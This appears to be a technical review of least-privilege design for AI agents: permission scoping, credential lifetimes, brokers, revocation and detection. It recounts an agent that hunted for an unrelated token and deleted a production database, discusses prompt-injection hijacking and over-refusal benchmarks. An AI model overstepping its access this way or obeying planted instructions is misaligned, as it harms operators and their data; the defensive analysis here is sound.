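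Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't stop them from using unnecessary privilege. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because nothing in these scenarios looks harmful. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. The pattern probably matters more than the exact rates, because the simulated tools were interchangeable, which real tools seldom are, and stronger models have come out since.

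### Predicting the scope before the agent starts

If the agent's own behavior is a poor guide, a separate system can read the task description and grant only the permissions the task needs. Noyan built and tested such a system in September 2026 (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*). It grants a permission only if the permission is within the fixed maximum for the user's department, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. One rule stops most departments from combining database access with web requests, because an agent with both could send data out of the company.

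The dataset contained 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task listed the permissions it needed, from a set of fifteen. Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so that granting all fifteen scored 31. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, tiny by current standards, which Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks in about fourteen minutes. The baselines were a simple word-frequency method and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model given six worked examples. These are the results on the remaining 100 tasks.

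| | Word frequency | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks missing at least one needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct) had to average at least 0.90 over the fifteen types. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. With RoBERTa-large, about one task in five would have failed or needed someone to step in.

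The whole system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions, compared with 27.9% for the department ceilings alone. The 84.4% is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against an agent that holds all fifteen permissions, which no careful company would allow. The department ceilings are a fairer baseline, and the classifier removed 78.3% of what they left. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system wrongly removed, and 23% of tasks ended up without something they needed. However, at the setting used for this test, the classifier granted an average risk weight of about 4.9 per task, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary.

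Every task in the data was legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier performs under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too many permissions if an attacker alters the task description. But the classifier never sees what the agent reads later, so a hijacked agent can't persuade it to grant more. This protection is strong if the repair agent's task comes from an engineer, but if the task comes from an automatic alert that quotes an error message, an outsider may have written part of the description.

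Other designs also fix the scope before the agent reads untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose permissions the host freezes before the agent reads the repository. Each sub-agent has a different set, so the one that runs tests need not be able to edit code. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having a planner write out every step first, then giving an executor only the tool for its current step. Text the executor reads can still corrupt the contents of a later step, such as the body of an email, but it can't add a step.

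The repair agent can't plan the whole job this way, because it doesn't know what to repair until it has read the logs. It could instead diagnose the fault with read-only permissions and then receive permission to update one named deployment. Whoever grants that permission has to rely on a diagnosis that untrusted text may have influenced, but the decision is small and easy to check.

### Letting the scope widen

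*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025, revised May 2026) describes the most developed system for widening an agent's permissions during a task. A policy in Progent is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes a new one as results come in. A solver then checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the current one already allows. If so, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, and the operator can have a person decide or set a fixed answer.

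For the repair agent, the first policy might allow only reading in staging. When the log shows that an image is missing, the model proposes adding the right to update checkout, and Progent asks for approval. Once the agent has found the correct image name, the model narrows the new right to that image, which needs no approval. If the log also contains a planted instruction to read production secrets and the model proposes adding that right, Progent still sends the proposal to the approver because it expands the policy.

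On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which planted instructions try to hijack office assistants, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, and the agents remained about as useful as before. Neither benchmark tests agents that run infrastructure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected in March that hostile tool results might cause the model to loosen the policy. The solver check in Progent's May version prevents this from happening silently, but it can't detect a first policy that was already too wide or an approver who isn't paying attention.

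Noyan's classifier decides everything at the start. According to Noyan, Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) instead generates a policy when the agent tries to act and checks the action against it. MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and enforces the part that the task needs. Whichever method widens an agent's permissions, they also have to be narrowed again. PORTICO, a system described in *Lingering Authority* (2026), grants access to one resource for one kind of effect. When that stage of the work ends, it removes the access from the agent's list of tools and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

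### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed charging agents for privilege. Under their design, which they call elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more within limits that its owner has set. Each loan expires, and more powerful rights expire sooner. With the suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, an agent could borrow a read right for 60 minutes and a write right for 20. While it holds borrowed rights, it pays for them from a budget at the rate

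ρ = *s* · Σ *h w*

where the sum runs over the borrowed rights, *w* is a right's weight, and *h* is a surcharge that grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The main one is to have untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, all in one session. An agent with one of these pays 1.5 times the basic rate, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The service that issues credentials refuses the third at any price. It also remembers. An agent that has read private data can't obtain an outside channel by giving up its access to the data, because the data is still in its context.

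If the agent starts a period of *t* minutes with a budget *b* that refills at *r* per minute, the total weight of the rights it borrows, multiplied by the time it holds them, can't exceed *b* + *rt* plus any extra credit from the owner. In the paper's example, the budget is 600 and refills at 5 per minute, so the limit for one hour is 900. Before any surcharge, that is enough for five write rights held the whole time. The limit is loose, and it restricts exposure rather than harm, since an agent can leak a file within seconds of gaining access.

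A small simulation of a coding agent illustrates the design. To fix a failing build, the agent borrows read access, then write access for 6 minutes, and returns both, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units. In the second case, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget runs out. The design bars it from publishing anything, and the owner receives one obviously strange request for access to 22 more repositories.

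The authors say that this simulation is not an empirical result, and they did not measure attacks, false denials or delays. The guarantees also assume that every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuing service, which the authors call their most demanding assumption. A forgotten password in a build log would violate this assumption. The ban on combinations will also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception. A hijacked agent can stop the real task by using up the whole budget.

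Agents may choose less privileged tools if they can see how much privilege each tool carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using eight models and the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues' study, without enforcing any limits on tool use. They labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a privilege score from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels reduced the share of scenarios in which the agent used a high-privilege tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. An instruction to follow least privilege reduced it to 9.9%, and the labels and instruction together reduced it to 2.9%. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't help any model.

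However, labels alone mostly just delayed the use of high-privilege tools. The agents tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time, and then used a high-privilege one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. With both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it often gave up after three errors, and without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

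### How good are the approvers?

If an agent's permissions can be widened, someone has to approve or deny the change. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that people approve broad access to get on with their work. The rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests from a coding agent are presumably legitimate. But someone who has just approved a long run of requests is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

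Companies have started using models to make these decisions. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's classifier for this purpose wrongly approved 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) reports worse results for the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which it tested partly on tasks from software operations. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the user's authorization, and neither a stronger model nor more context consistently helped.

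Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools returned, so no checker could have known them. When the researchers stated the rules explicitly and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents attempted an action that broke them.

However, extra information can also lead models to refuse legitimate requests. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs requests that a model should carry out with similar ones that it should refuse. In one group of tests, where labels showed the source of each instruction, ten models on average refused 91% of the requests they should refuse but carried out only 58% of those they should carry out. Both kinds of error also appear in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), where some models explored too broadly and others abandoned legitimate work.

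People would probably decide better if they were asked fewer, better questions. The elastic design groups several requests into one, so a strange pattern stands out. It also builds the explanation from facts that the issuing service holds, such as the task and the rights requested. It leaves out the agent's own account, which a planted instruction could have shaped. For the repair agent, an engineer should see "update deployment checkout in staging, for the task of restoring checkout". The agent's argument that the change is safe adds little and may mislead.

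### When every step is allowed

Critics object that the analysis so far treats a task as safe if each of its actions is safe, when a sequence of permitted actions can still cause harm. The repair agent is allowed to read logs in staging and to comment on a public issue to say that a bug is fixed. If a log contains a customer's address and the agent quotes it in the comment, it leaks personal data without making a forbidden request. It could also take down all of staging by restarting forty services one after another, even though each restart is permitted.

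The combination rules in Noyan's system are a simple answer, but they are awkward to apply in advance. With the classifier switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that a system should enforce these rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

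*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes replacing permissions with effects. A user would grant the right to disclose a particular summary to Alice, for example, rather than the right to send email. Each service would publish an effect contract, a signed list of everything a given call might cause, including effects on third parties. The system would allow a call only if the user had granted every effect in its contract. Labels would travel with data and restrict where it may go, and a shared ledger would track totals. Without the ledger, two sub-agents that were each permitted one purchase would make two in total.

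The central guarantee is that if every contract lists all the effects of its call, and every effect has to pass a check, then any effect that occurs is in some *κ*(*c*) and therefore in *C*. A planted instruction can still steer the agent among the effects that the user allowed, but it can't add a new one.

The drawbacks come from those two conditions. Somebody has to write and sign a contract for every service and update it with each new version, and a wrong contract breaks the guarantee without any warning. If a call's effects can't be specified precisely in advance, the service's contract has to be broad, and the system will then refuse harmless calls. The ledger must always be available, because the system stops when it isn't. The labels must also be preserved whenever they pass from one system to another. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their model and found none that covers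 all of it. They haven't measured their own design in use.

For the repair agent, the idea works better for some actions than for others. The effects of restarting a service are easy to list, but deploying a new image can do whatever the code in that image does. An accurate contract for a deployment would therefore be nearly unlimited, and the system would refuse the agent's most important action. The team can still easily borrow parts of the idea, such as capping the number of deployments the agent changes in an hour and keeping it from posting anywhere public after it has read logs.

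### Who is expected to set the scope

Governments have begun to say who should do this work, mostly in guidance without legal force. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorization. In a draft, the country's Cyber Security Agency adds that each agent in a system should have its own privileges. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells companies that deploy agents to grant only the permissions a task needs and never to run an agent with administrator rights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has suggested different levels of trust for different uses of an agent.

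Developers, deploying companies and cloud providers are starting to divide responsibility for an agent's permissions according to what each can see. The developer builds the agent so that its permissions can change with the current task, and adds a check before each tool call. The deploying company knows its own systems, so it sets the actual limits and decides which actions need fresh approval. The cloud provider supplies isolated environments that enforce those limits. A company that fills more than one of these roles takes on the duties of each. Developers can't do all of this themselves, because anyone can download an open-source agent and run it with full rights on a company laptop.

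Official guidance is much clearer about the goal than about the method. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also argues that permissions should come from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the release pipeline, but notes that nobody has tested how well runtime policy checks work in software repositories. The team that runs the repair agent has to decide which permissions it needs. An agent or a classifier can't work out from "Fix staging" that the sessions service is off limits during a product demonstration, or that only the database group may change a certain setting. The team has to write such rules down before it can expect any system to enforce them.

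## Issuing, holding and revoking credentials

A written rule takes effect only when some system connects it to the credential the agent presents. Kubernetes gives the repair agent's pod signed tokens, and AWS exchanges one of them for a temporary cloud credential.

### From a pod's token to a cloud credential

The older way to connect a cluster to AWS is to create a permanent AWS key and store it in the pod. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody deletes it. With workload identity, the pod proves which service account it runs under and receives a credential that soon expires. The exchange has five steps.

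1. The pod's configuration asks for a token meant for AWS. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs on each node, requests the token from the control plane and writes it to a file in the pod.
2. The control plane signs the token with the cluster's private key. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the token lists its issuer, its expiry time, the pod, the service account and its audience, which is the service it is meant for.
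3. The agent's software sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. As AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* notes, this call needs no AWS credential, so the pod doesn't have to store one.
4. AWS checks the signature against public keys that the cluster publishes. It also checks the expiry time, the audience and the role's trust policy.
5. AWS returns a key identifier, a secret key and a session token, which together make up the temporary credential. The software signs its requests with the secret key and repeats the exchange before the credential expires.

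The trust policy needs the most care. It has to name the cluster as an identity provider, but if it sets no other conditions, any pod in the cluster that can get a suitable token can assume the role. The policy should also require that the token belong to the repair agent's service account and carry the expected audience. AWS warns of a similar gap with Cognito, its login service for apps, where a trust policy without an audience condition may admit users from an unintended pool.

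CloudTrail can log the exchange along with the token's subject, which for a pod is its namespace and service account. The session also has a name, but the caller chooses it, so the subject is better evidence of who made the request.

### How long credentials last

| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token for a pod | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Set by the cluster's operator |
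| AWS role session from a signed token | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Set on the role, from 1 to 12 hours |
| AWS role session from another role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS session from a user's permanent key | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Manually stored Kubernetes token, or permanent AWS key | None | No expiry | No expiry |

The figures come from the Kubernetes and AWS documentation, including AWS's one-hour limit on a session that one role obtains from another. Some clusters effectively have no maximum lifetime for pod tokens. On OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, the default maximum is 2³² seconds, or about 136 years, according to Red Hat's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*.

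Kubernetes tokens can stay valid for much longer than the one-hour default. Gardener, an open-source project for managing clusters, documents a setting that extends automatically mounted tokens to as much as a year. The setting is on by default so that older programs that never reload their token keep working. An example token in Kubernetes' own documentation expires 365 days after issue, with a separate warning time about an hour after issue. The kubelet still replaces the file once the token passes 80% of its intended lifetime or is 24 hours old, but a copy of the old token can stay valid for the rest of the year if the pod keeps running. Operators whose programs all reload their tokens should turn the extension off.

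Short lifetimes mainly protect against the misuse of copied credentials, such as a token that ends up in a log or is obtained by an outsider. They do little to restrain the agent itself, because the kubelet keeps supplying its pod with fresh tokens and the agent can exchange each one for a new AWS credential. A 15-minute credential limits a misbehaving repair agent to 15 minutes only if something also stops the next exchange.

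### Limits on what a credential can do

For the checkout repair, a session policy might limit the role to reading checkout's configuration in the bucket. AWS caps session policies at 2,048 characters, which leaves little room for long lists of named resources.

A larger problem is that the caller supplies the session policy. If the repair agent makes the exchange itself, it can request a second credential without the policy, and AWS will grant it every permission the role allows. A session policy therefore restricts an agent only when a trusted service makes the exchange and the agent has no token that AWS would accept.

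A token's audience limits where it works. A service should reject a token meant for another audience, so a log collector that obtains the agent's AWS token can't use it to log in to the cluster. The automatically mounted token works only for the Kubernetes control plane. The team can't change that token's audience, so they have to request a separate token for every other service.

A policy can also restrict where requests come from. The team could deny any use of the agent's role from outside the cluster's private network, which would make a stolen credential useless on someone else's computer. This doesn't restrict the agent itself, since its requests come from inside the network. A blanket rule may also break legitimate work when an AWS service makes a request on the agent's behalf from its own address.

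Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A stronger kind includes the fingerprint of a public key, and the holder must prove with each request or connection that it has the matching private key. A copied token is useless without that key. This helps against an agent that searches for credentials only if the key is stored where the agent can't read it, such as in a hardware chip or a separate process, rather than in a file next to the token. Two internet standards, published in 2020 and 2023, add such tokens to OAuth, a widely used set of rules for letting one program act for a user at another service.

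Kubernetes' "bound" pod tokens are tied to the existence of a pod, not to a key, so a copy works from another machine while the pod exists. The token names the node where the pod runs, but as Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* points out, the control plane doesn't verify that information when someone presents the token. AWS's temporary credentials are slightly better protected in transit, because the secret key signs each request and is never sent with it, but someone who copies the whole credential can still use it.

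### Acting for a person and starting sub-agents

So far the credential has identified only the agent. Suppose an engineer named Ines asks the repair agent to restore checkout, and the agent's role also covers services that Ines isn't allowed to access. A credential that names only the agent would let her use the agent to do things she isn't permitted to do herself.

Delegation tokens address this by naming both parties. OAuth's 2020 token exchange standard has one field for the subject, here Ines, and another for the actor, here the repair agent. A service can then allow a request only if it falls within Ines's rights, the agent's rights and the task scope. It can also log that the agent acted on Ines's behalf.

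Surapani and colleagues extend this to a whole chain, in which a person, the company that runs the agent, the main agent and a sub-agent each pass on authority until a request reaches a tool. In a well-formed system, rights only shrink along the way. If *S*₀ is what Ines delegated and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are what each later agent receives, then

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

and no credential in the chain should outlast the one before it. If the repair agent starts a sub-agent to search the logs of three services, the sub-agent needs to read those logs for perhaps ten minutes. It doesn't need the right to update checkout. A planted instruction in a log could then mislead the sub-agent, and perhaps its report to the main agent, but couldn't make it deploy anything.

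Existing systems don't guarantee that rights shrink with each delegation. Under the OAuth standard, a token can record earlier actors in a chain, but services are supposed to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor. The issuer therefore has to narrow a sub-agent's token when issuing it. On AWS, a session policy narrows the rights of the role being assumed, not those of the session that made the call. If a trust policy lets an agent with a tightly restricted session assume another role, its sub-agent could end up with more rights than the agent has. A trusted issuing service can prevent this by comparing the sub-agent's scope with the agent's before requesting the credential.

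AWS's source identity can partly substitute for the two-party token. It is a label, such as "ines", that an identity provider or a trusted service sets when a session starts. Nobody can change it afterwards, and it carries over when the session assumes another role, whereas the session name can change at that point. A trust policy can refuse sessions that lack the label. Kubernetes' standard pod tokens have no field for it, so the team needs an intermediary service to set it.

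Real chains also branch and merge. If one log-searching agent serves both the repair agent and a billing agent, it should use only the rights that came with the current request, not everything its two callers have given it. Branching also makes it easier for permitted steps to add up to harm, as when ten sub-agents restart four deployments each. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identify limiting such totals as one of the main unresolved gaps in how agents obtain authority.

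### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Even a short-lived, narrow credential can leak if it sits where the agent's code runs. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, describes a flaw that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. A helper function for installing software in the agent's sandbox didn't check its input strictly enough, so untrusted text could run commands there. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, those commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials.

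Amazon released a fix in April 2026 and published a security bulletin on the flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (AWS, 2026), in June. Garcia found a way past the fix, and a second fix followed in July. AWS (2026) told customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in a product for agents, where the model generates most of the input. The commands stayed inside the sandbox, but the credential was there too and could work outside it. What an intruder could do with the credential depended on the role, so a customer who had attached no role, or one with few permissions, had much less to lose.

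A credential broker takes the secret out of that environment. This trusted service holds the secret and makes authenticated requests for the agent, which never sees it. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a broker made by their employer, Corvic. A request passes through it roughly as follows.

1. An administrator stores the secret in the broker along with the one web address it is for and the way that service expects to receive it. This record is a connector.
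2. The agent receives the connector's identifier but not the secret.
3. The agent's code writes an ordinary request, without any login information, and sends it.
4. The broker intercepts the request outside the agent's process and compares its destination with the connector's address.
5. If they match, the broker adds the secret and forwards the request. If they don't, it adds nothing.
6. The service's response goes back to the agent.

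The same approach can work for AWS, but the broker has to sign each finished request, since adding a fixed secret isn't enough. The broker can also make the exchange for the pod and supply the session policy, so the agent can't leave the policy out.

### The vault experiment of September 2026

On September 27, Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker from inside the sandbox where its agents run code. They ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a US economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. They counted 16 probes across seven kinds of control, and all gave the expected result.

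In the main positive result, code that held no credential successfully made an authenticated request to GitHub. The researchers then looked for the secret where the agent might find it. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a credential, and none of 12 common storage locations existed. Three websites that return whatever they receive showed no login information. A request to OpenAI's API, which the connector didn't cover, failed for lack of authentication. Requests to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata services timed out.

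The FRED connector failed because the broker had stored the key as a header, but FRED requires it as part of the web address. The failed request didn't disclose anything. The researchers report this failure separately from the 16 passes. It somewhat weakens the FRED experiment, because only the GitHub experiment shows a secret that worked at its own destination and stayed hidden elsewhere.

The researchers ran sixteen checks on their own broker, which show that it basically works, and they claim little more than that. They searched for known credential formats and could have missed others. They didn't test redirects, renewed OAuth tokens, browser tools or a destination that an attacker controls. No agent tried to break out, and the researchers didn't plant instructions to make one try. They suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the broker, which would be far more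 informative.

A broker also concentrates risk, because it may hold the secrets of every agent in the company and a flaw in it could expose them all. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's disclosure in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets users had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications.

### What a broker can't prevent

A broker keeps the agent from copying a secret, but the agent can still use it for anything the broker forwards. If the stored GitHub token can delete repositories, a hijacked agent can delete one by naming the connector. In the researchers' risk scores, which they present as judgments and not measurements, the broker reduces the risk of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. The risk from a connector with too many rights falls only from 20 to 15, and the risk from prompt injection from 25 to 12.

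A broker should therefore also check each requested action. For the repair agent, it could forward requests to update checkout and refuse everything else, which is useful when the outside service offers only broad tokens. It should refuse calls that create new keys or tokens, because the service would return the new secret in its response, giving the agent its own credential. The broker must also identify the calling agent, or any program that can reach the broker could use every connector.

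Another option is to separate proposing a change from making it. KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs* describes this for Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from written descriptions. The agent uses read-only credentials to produce a saved plan, a person reviews it, and a separate identity applies exactly that plan. The reviewer has to look closely, since replacing a database can destroy its data just as deleting it does. If possible, the agent should also have no access to Terraform's record of existing resources, which often contains passwords in plain text. This restriction is awkward because Terraform normally reads the record to make a plan.

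### Ending access early

Credentials eventually expire on their own, but an hour is a long time to wait during an incident. Revocation works differently for the pod's token and the AWS credential.

Kubernetes has no command that cancels a single pod token. To revoke one, the operator deletes the pod, and the control plane stops accepting the pod's tokens no later than 60 seconds after the deletion time, which usually includes a grace period for the pod to shut down. However, according to the Kubernetes documentation, a service that checks tokens offline, using only the published public keys, can't detect the deletion and will accept the tokens until they expire.

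AWS checks the tokens in this way. Anyone who copied the agent's AWS token can therefore still exchange it after the pod's deletion. If the token lasts for a time *T* and the AWS credential for a time *C*, someone could make the exchange just before the token expires and keep access until

*T* + *C*

after its issue. With the defaults, that is two hours. With the minimum lifetimes it is 25 minutes, and with a one-hour token and a role set to 12 hours it is 13 hours. Access can last longer still if the session can assume other roles, because each new session has its own expiry time.

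AWS cannot cancel a temporary credential before it expires, but it evaluates the credential's permissions at every use, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An operator can therefore block the credential by denying its permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a policy to the role, denying every action on every resource to credentials issued before a given moment. AWS sets that moment about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the new policy is still spreading through its systems.

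This stops every current session of the role, including legitimate ones, which is another reason to give the repair agent a role that nothing else uses. A shared credential, like the one in the July 2026 intrusion, makes it hard to cut off one agent without the rest. Sessions that start after the cutoff work normally, so an agent that still has a valid token can repeat the exchange and regain access. The team must therefore also change the trust policy to reject the agent's service account, and the order of the steps matters.

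The denial applies to only one role, so it doesn't affect sessions that the agent has already obtained from another. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a policy can deny all requests with a certain source identity without affecting other sessions of the same role. The team could put this denial in the organization's policies to cover every role in the agent's account, provided that the sessions carried the source identity from the start.

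The cutoff doesn't apply to permanent AWS keys, because requests signed with them have no issue time. If the agent created or found such a key, it keeps that access until somebody finds and disables the key. Keys left behind after a clean-up also contributed to the July intrusion.

An explicit denial is safer than deleting a permission from the role, because deletion leaves any grant in a bucket's own policy in place. Changes also take time to spread. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that its identity service runs on computers around the world, so a change may not be visible everywhere at once. AWS allows a few minutes for policy changes. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that changes typically take two minutes, but that changes to a group can take hours. On Google Cloud, removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them, which is a drawback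 when access must be revoked urgently.

Revoking access requires a powerful permission. To block older sessions on AWS, a person or program must be able to write policies for the role, and could use the same permission to widen the role's access. An automatic revocation system should hold this permission only for the agents' roles, and the agents must have no way to change that system. A broker makes revocation easier because an operator can disable a connector, and the agent loses access at its next request. Nobody has to replace the secret, provided the agent never obtained a copy.

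### The token that PocketOS's agent found

These measures all apply to credentials that somebody issued to the agent. On April 24, 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a programming tool. The company's fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which its founder, Crane, wrote the day after the incident.

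The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete a volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to take the volume's backups with it, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old backup.

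When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, the agent seems to have gone wrong twice, first by looking for access elsewhere when it met an obstacle, and then by being mistaken about the volume. Its written rules against destructive actions didn't stop it.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's interface carried out the request as it would have for any program. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, but Crane didn't know this when he wrote.

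The two accounts disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by action, environment or resource, so each one had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or for one project and environment, but admits that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user logs in to. A token for the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume, even though its owner only wanted to change domains.

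Narrowing the agent's own credential wouldn't have helped here, because the agent used a different one. A limit on network origin probably wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was working on the machine where the token was stored. A token that expired soon after the domain change would have helped. A broker would also have helped by keeping the token out of the file, but the team would still have had to prevent the agent from using the domain connector to delete volumes. A company can also search its files for forgotten tokens before an agent does, and plant decoy credentials to detect when an agent is looking for tokens.

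Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume through its API, as it already did for deletions made on its website. API deletions used to take effect immediately. Railway also delays the deletion of backups by 48 hours. These delays protect customers whichever token an agent finds, as long as somebody notices the deletion within that time.

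## Detecting lateral movement and privilege escalation

A delay before deletion helps only if somebody notices what the agent has done. Three kinds of tripwire can alert a team when an agent gains rights nobody gave it or moves to systems outside its task. Audit log rules flag suspicious requests to the control plane. Sensors in a node's operating system record what programs do on that machine. Decoys are planted credentials, secrets or service accounts with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one is a warning.

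At PocketOS, a log rule might have flagged that a token previously used only to manage web domains was being used to delete a storage volume. A sensor might have recorded the agent opening a file unrelated to its task. A decoy token might have raised an alarm before the deletion if the agent had tried it before the real one.

### What the logs leave out by default

A detection rule can't respond to a request that was never logged. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster's control plane logs no audit events until the operator gives it an audit policy. The first rule in the policy that matches a request determines how much detail is logged. The "Metadata" level records who made the request, when, and on what object. "Request" adds the contents of the request, and "RequestResponse" also adds the reply.

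Logging at the Metadata level would show that the repair agent updated the checkout deployment, but not whether it changed the image or the service account. The team therefore needs the Request level for pods and deployments. Metadata is the better choice for secrets because the highest level would copy them into the log.

On AWS, CloudTrail logs management events by default, including creating or assuming a role. CloudTrail logs data events only if the customer asks for them (AWS, *Understanding CloudTrail events*). Data events include reading, writing and deleting stored files (AWS, *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?*). If the repair agent copied every file in its bucket, a default log would not record it.

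Logs also arrive late. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers them an average of about five minutes after a request, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. The title refers to the intrusion's fastest burst. A rule that runs on delivered log files can help the team understand such a burst but can't interrupt it.

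### Suspicious requests in the logs

After the July 2026 intrusion, the security company Elastic published a list of its rules for detecting similar attacks. Many cover the requests an agent would make as it explores a cluster, collects credentials and uses them elsewhere.

Repeated denials tend to be an early sign. Suppose the repair agent tries to read secrets in staging, then deployments in production, then the list of nodes, and Kubernetes denies every request. A single denial means little, but ten across several namespaces within a minute suggest that the agent is looking for a way around its limits. An agent that finds a permitted route, such as the path from the "edit" role through "release" to production, triggers no denials. An agent can also query the control plane for its own permissions without being denied, so Elastic has a rule for unusual queries of that kind too.

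An agent that reads secrets in bulk is usually gathering credentials for a later step. Elastic's rules flag requests that list secrets across the whole cluster and identities that read many secrets in quick succession. The right threshold depends on the identity. A deployment tool may read dozens of secrets an hour, but the repair agent's role doesn't permit it to read any, so even one attempt should trigger an alert. These rules don't detect secrets the agent finds elsewhere, such as in a build log.

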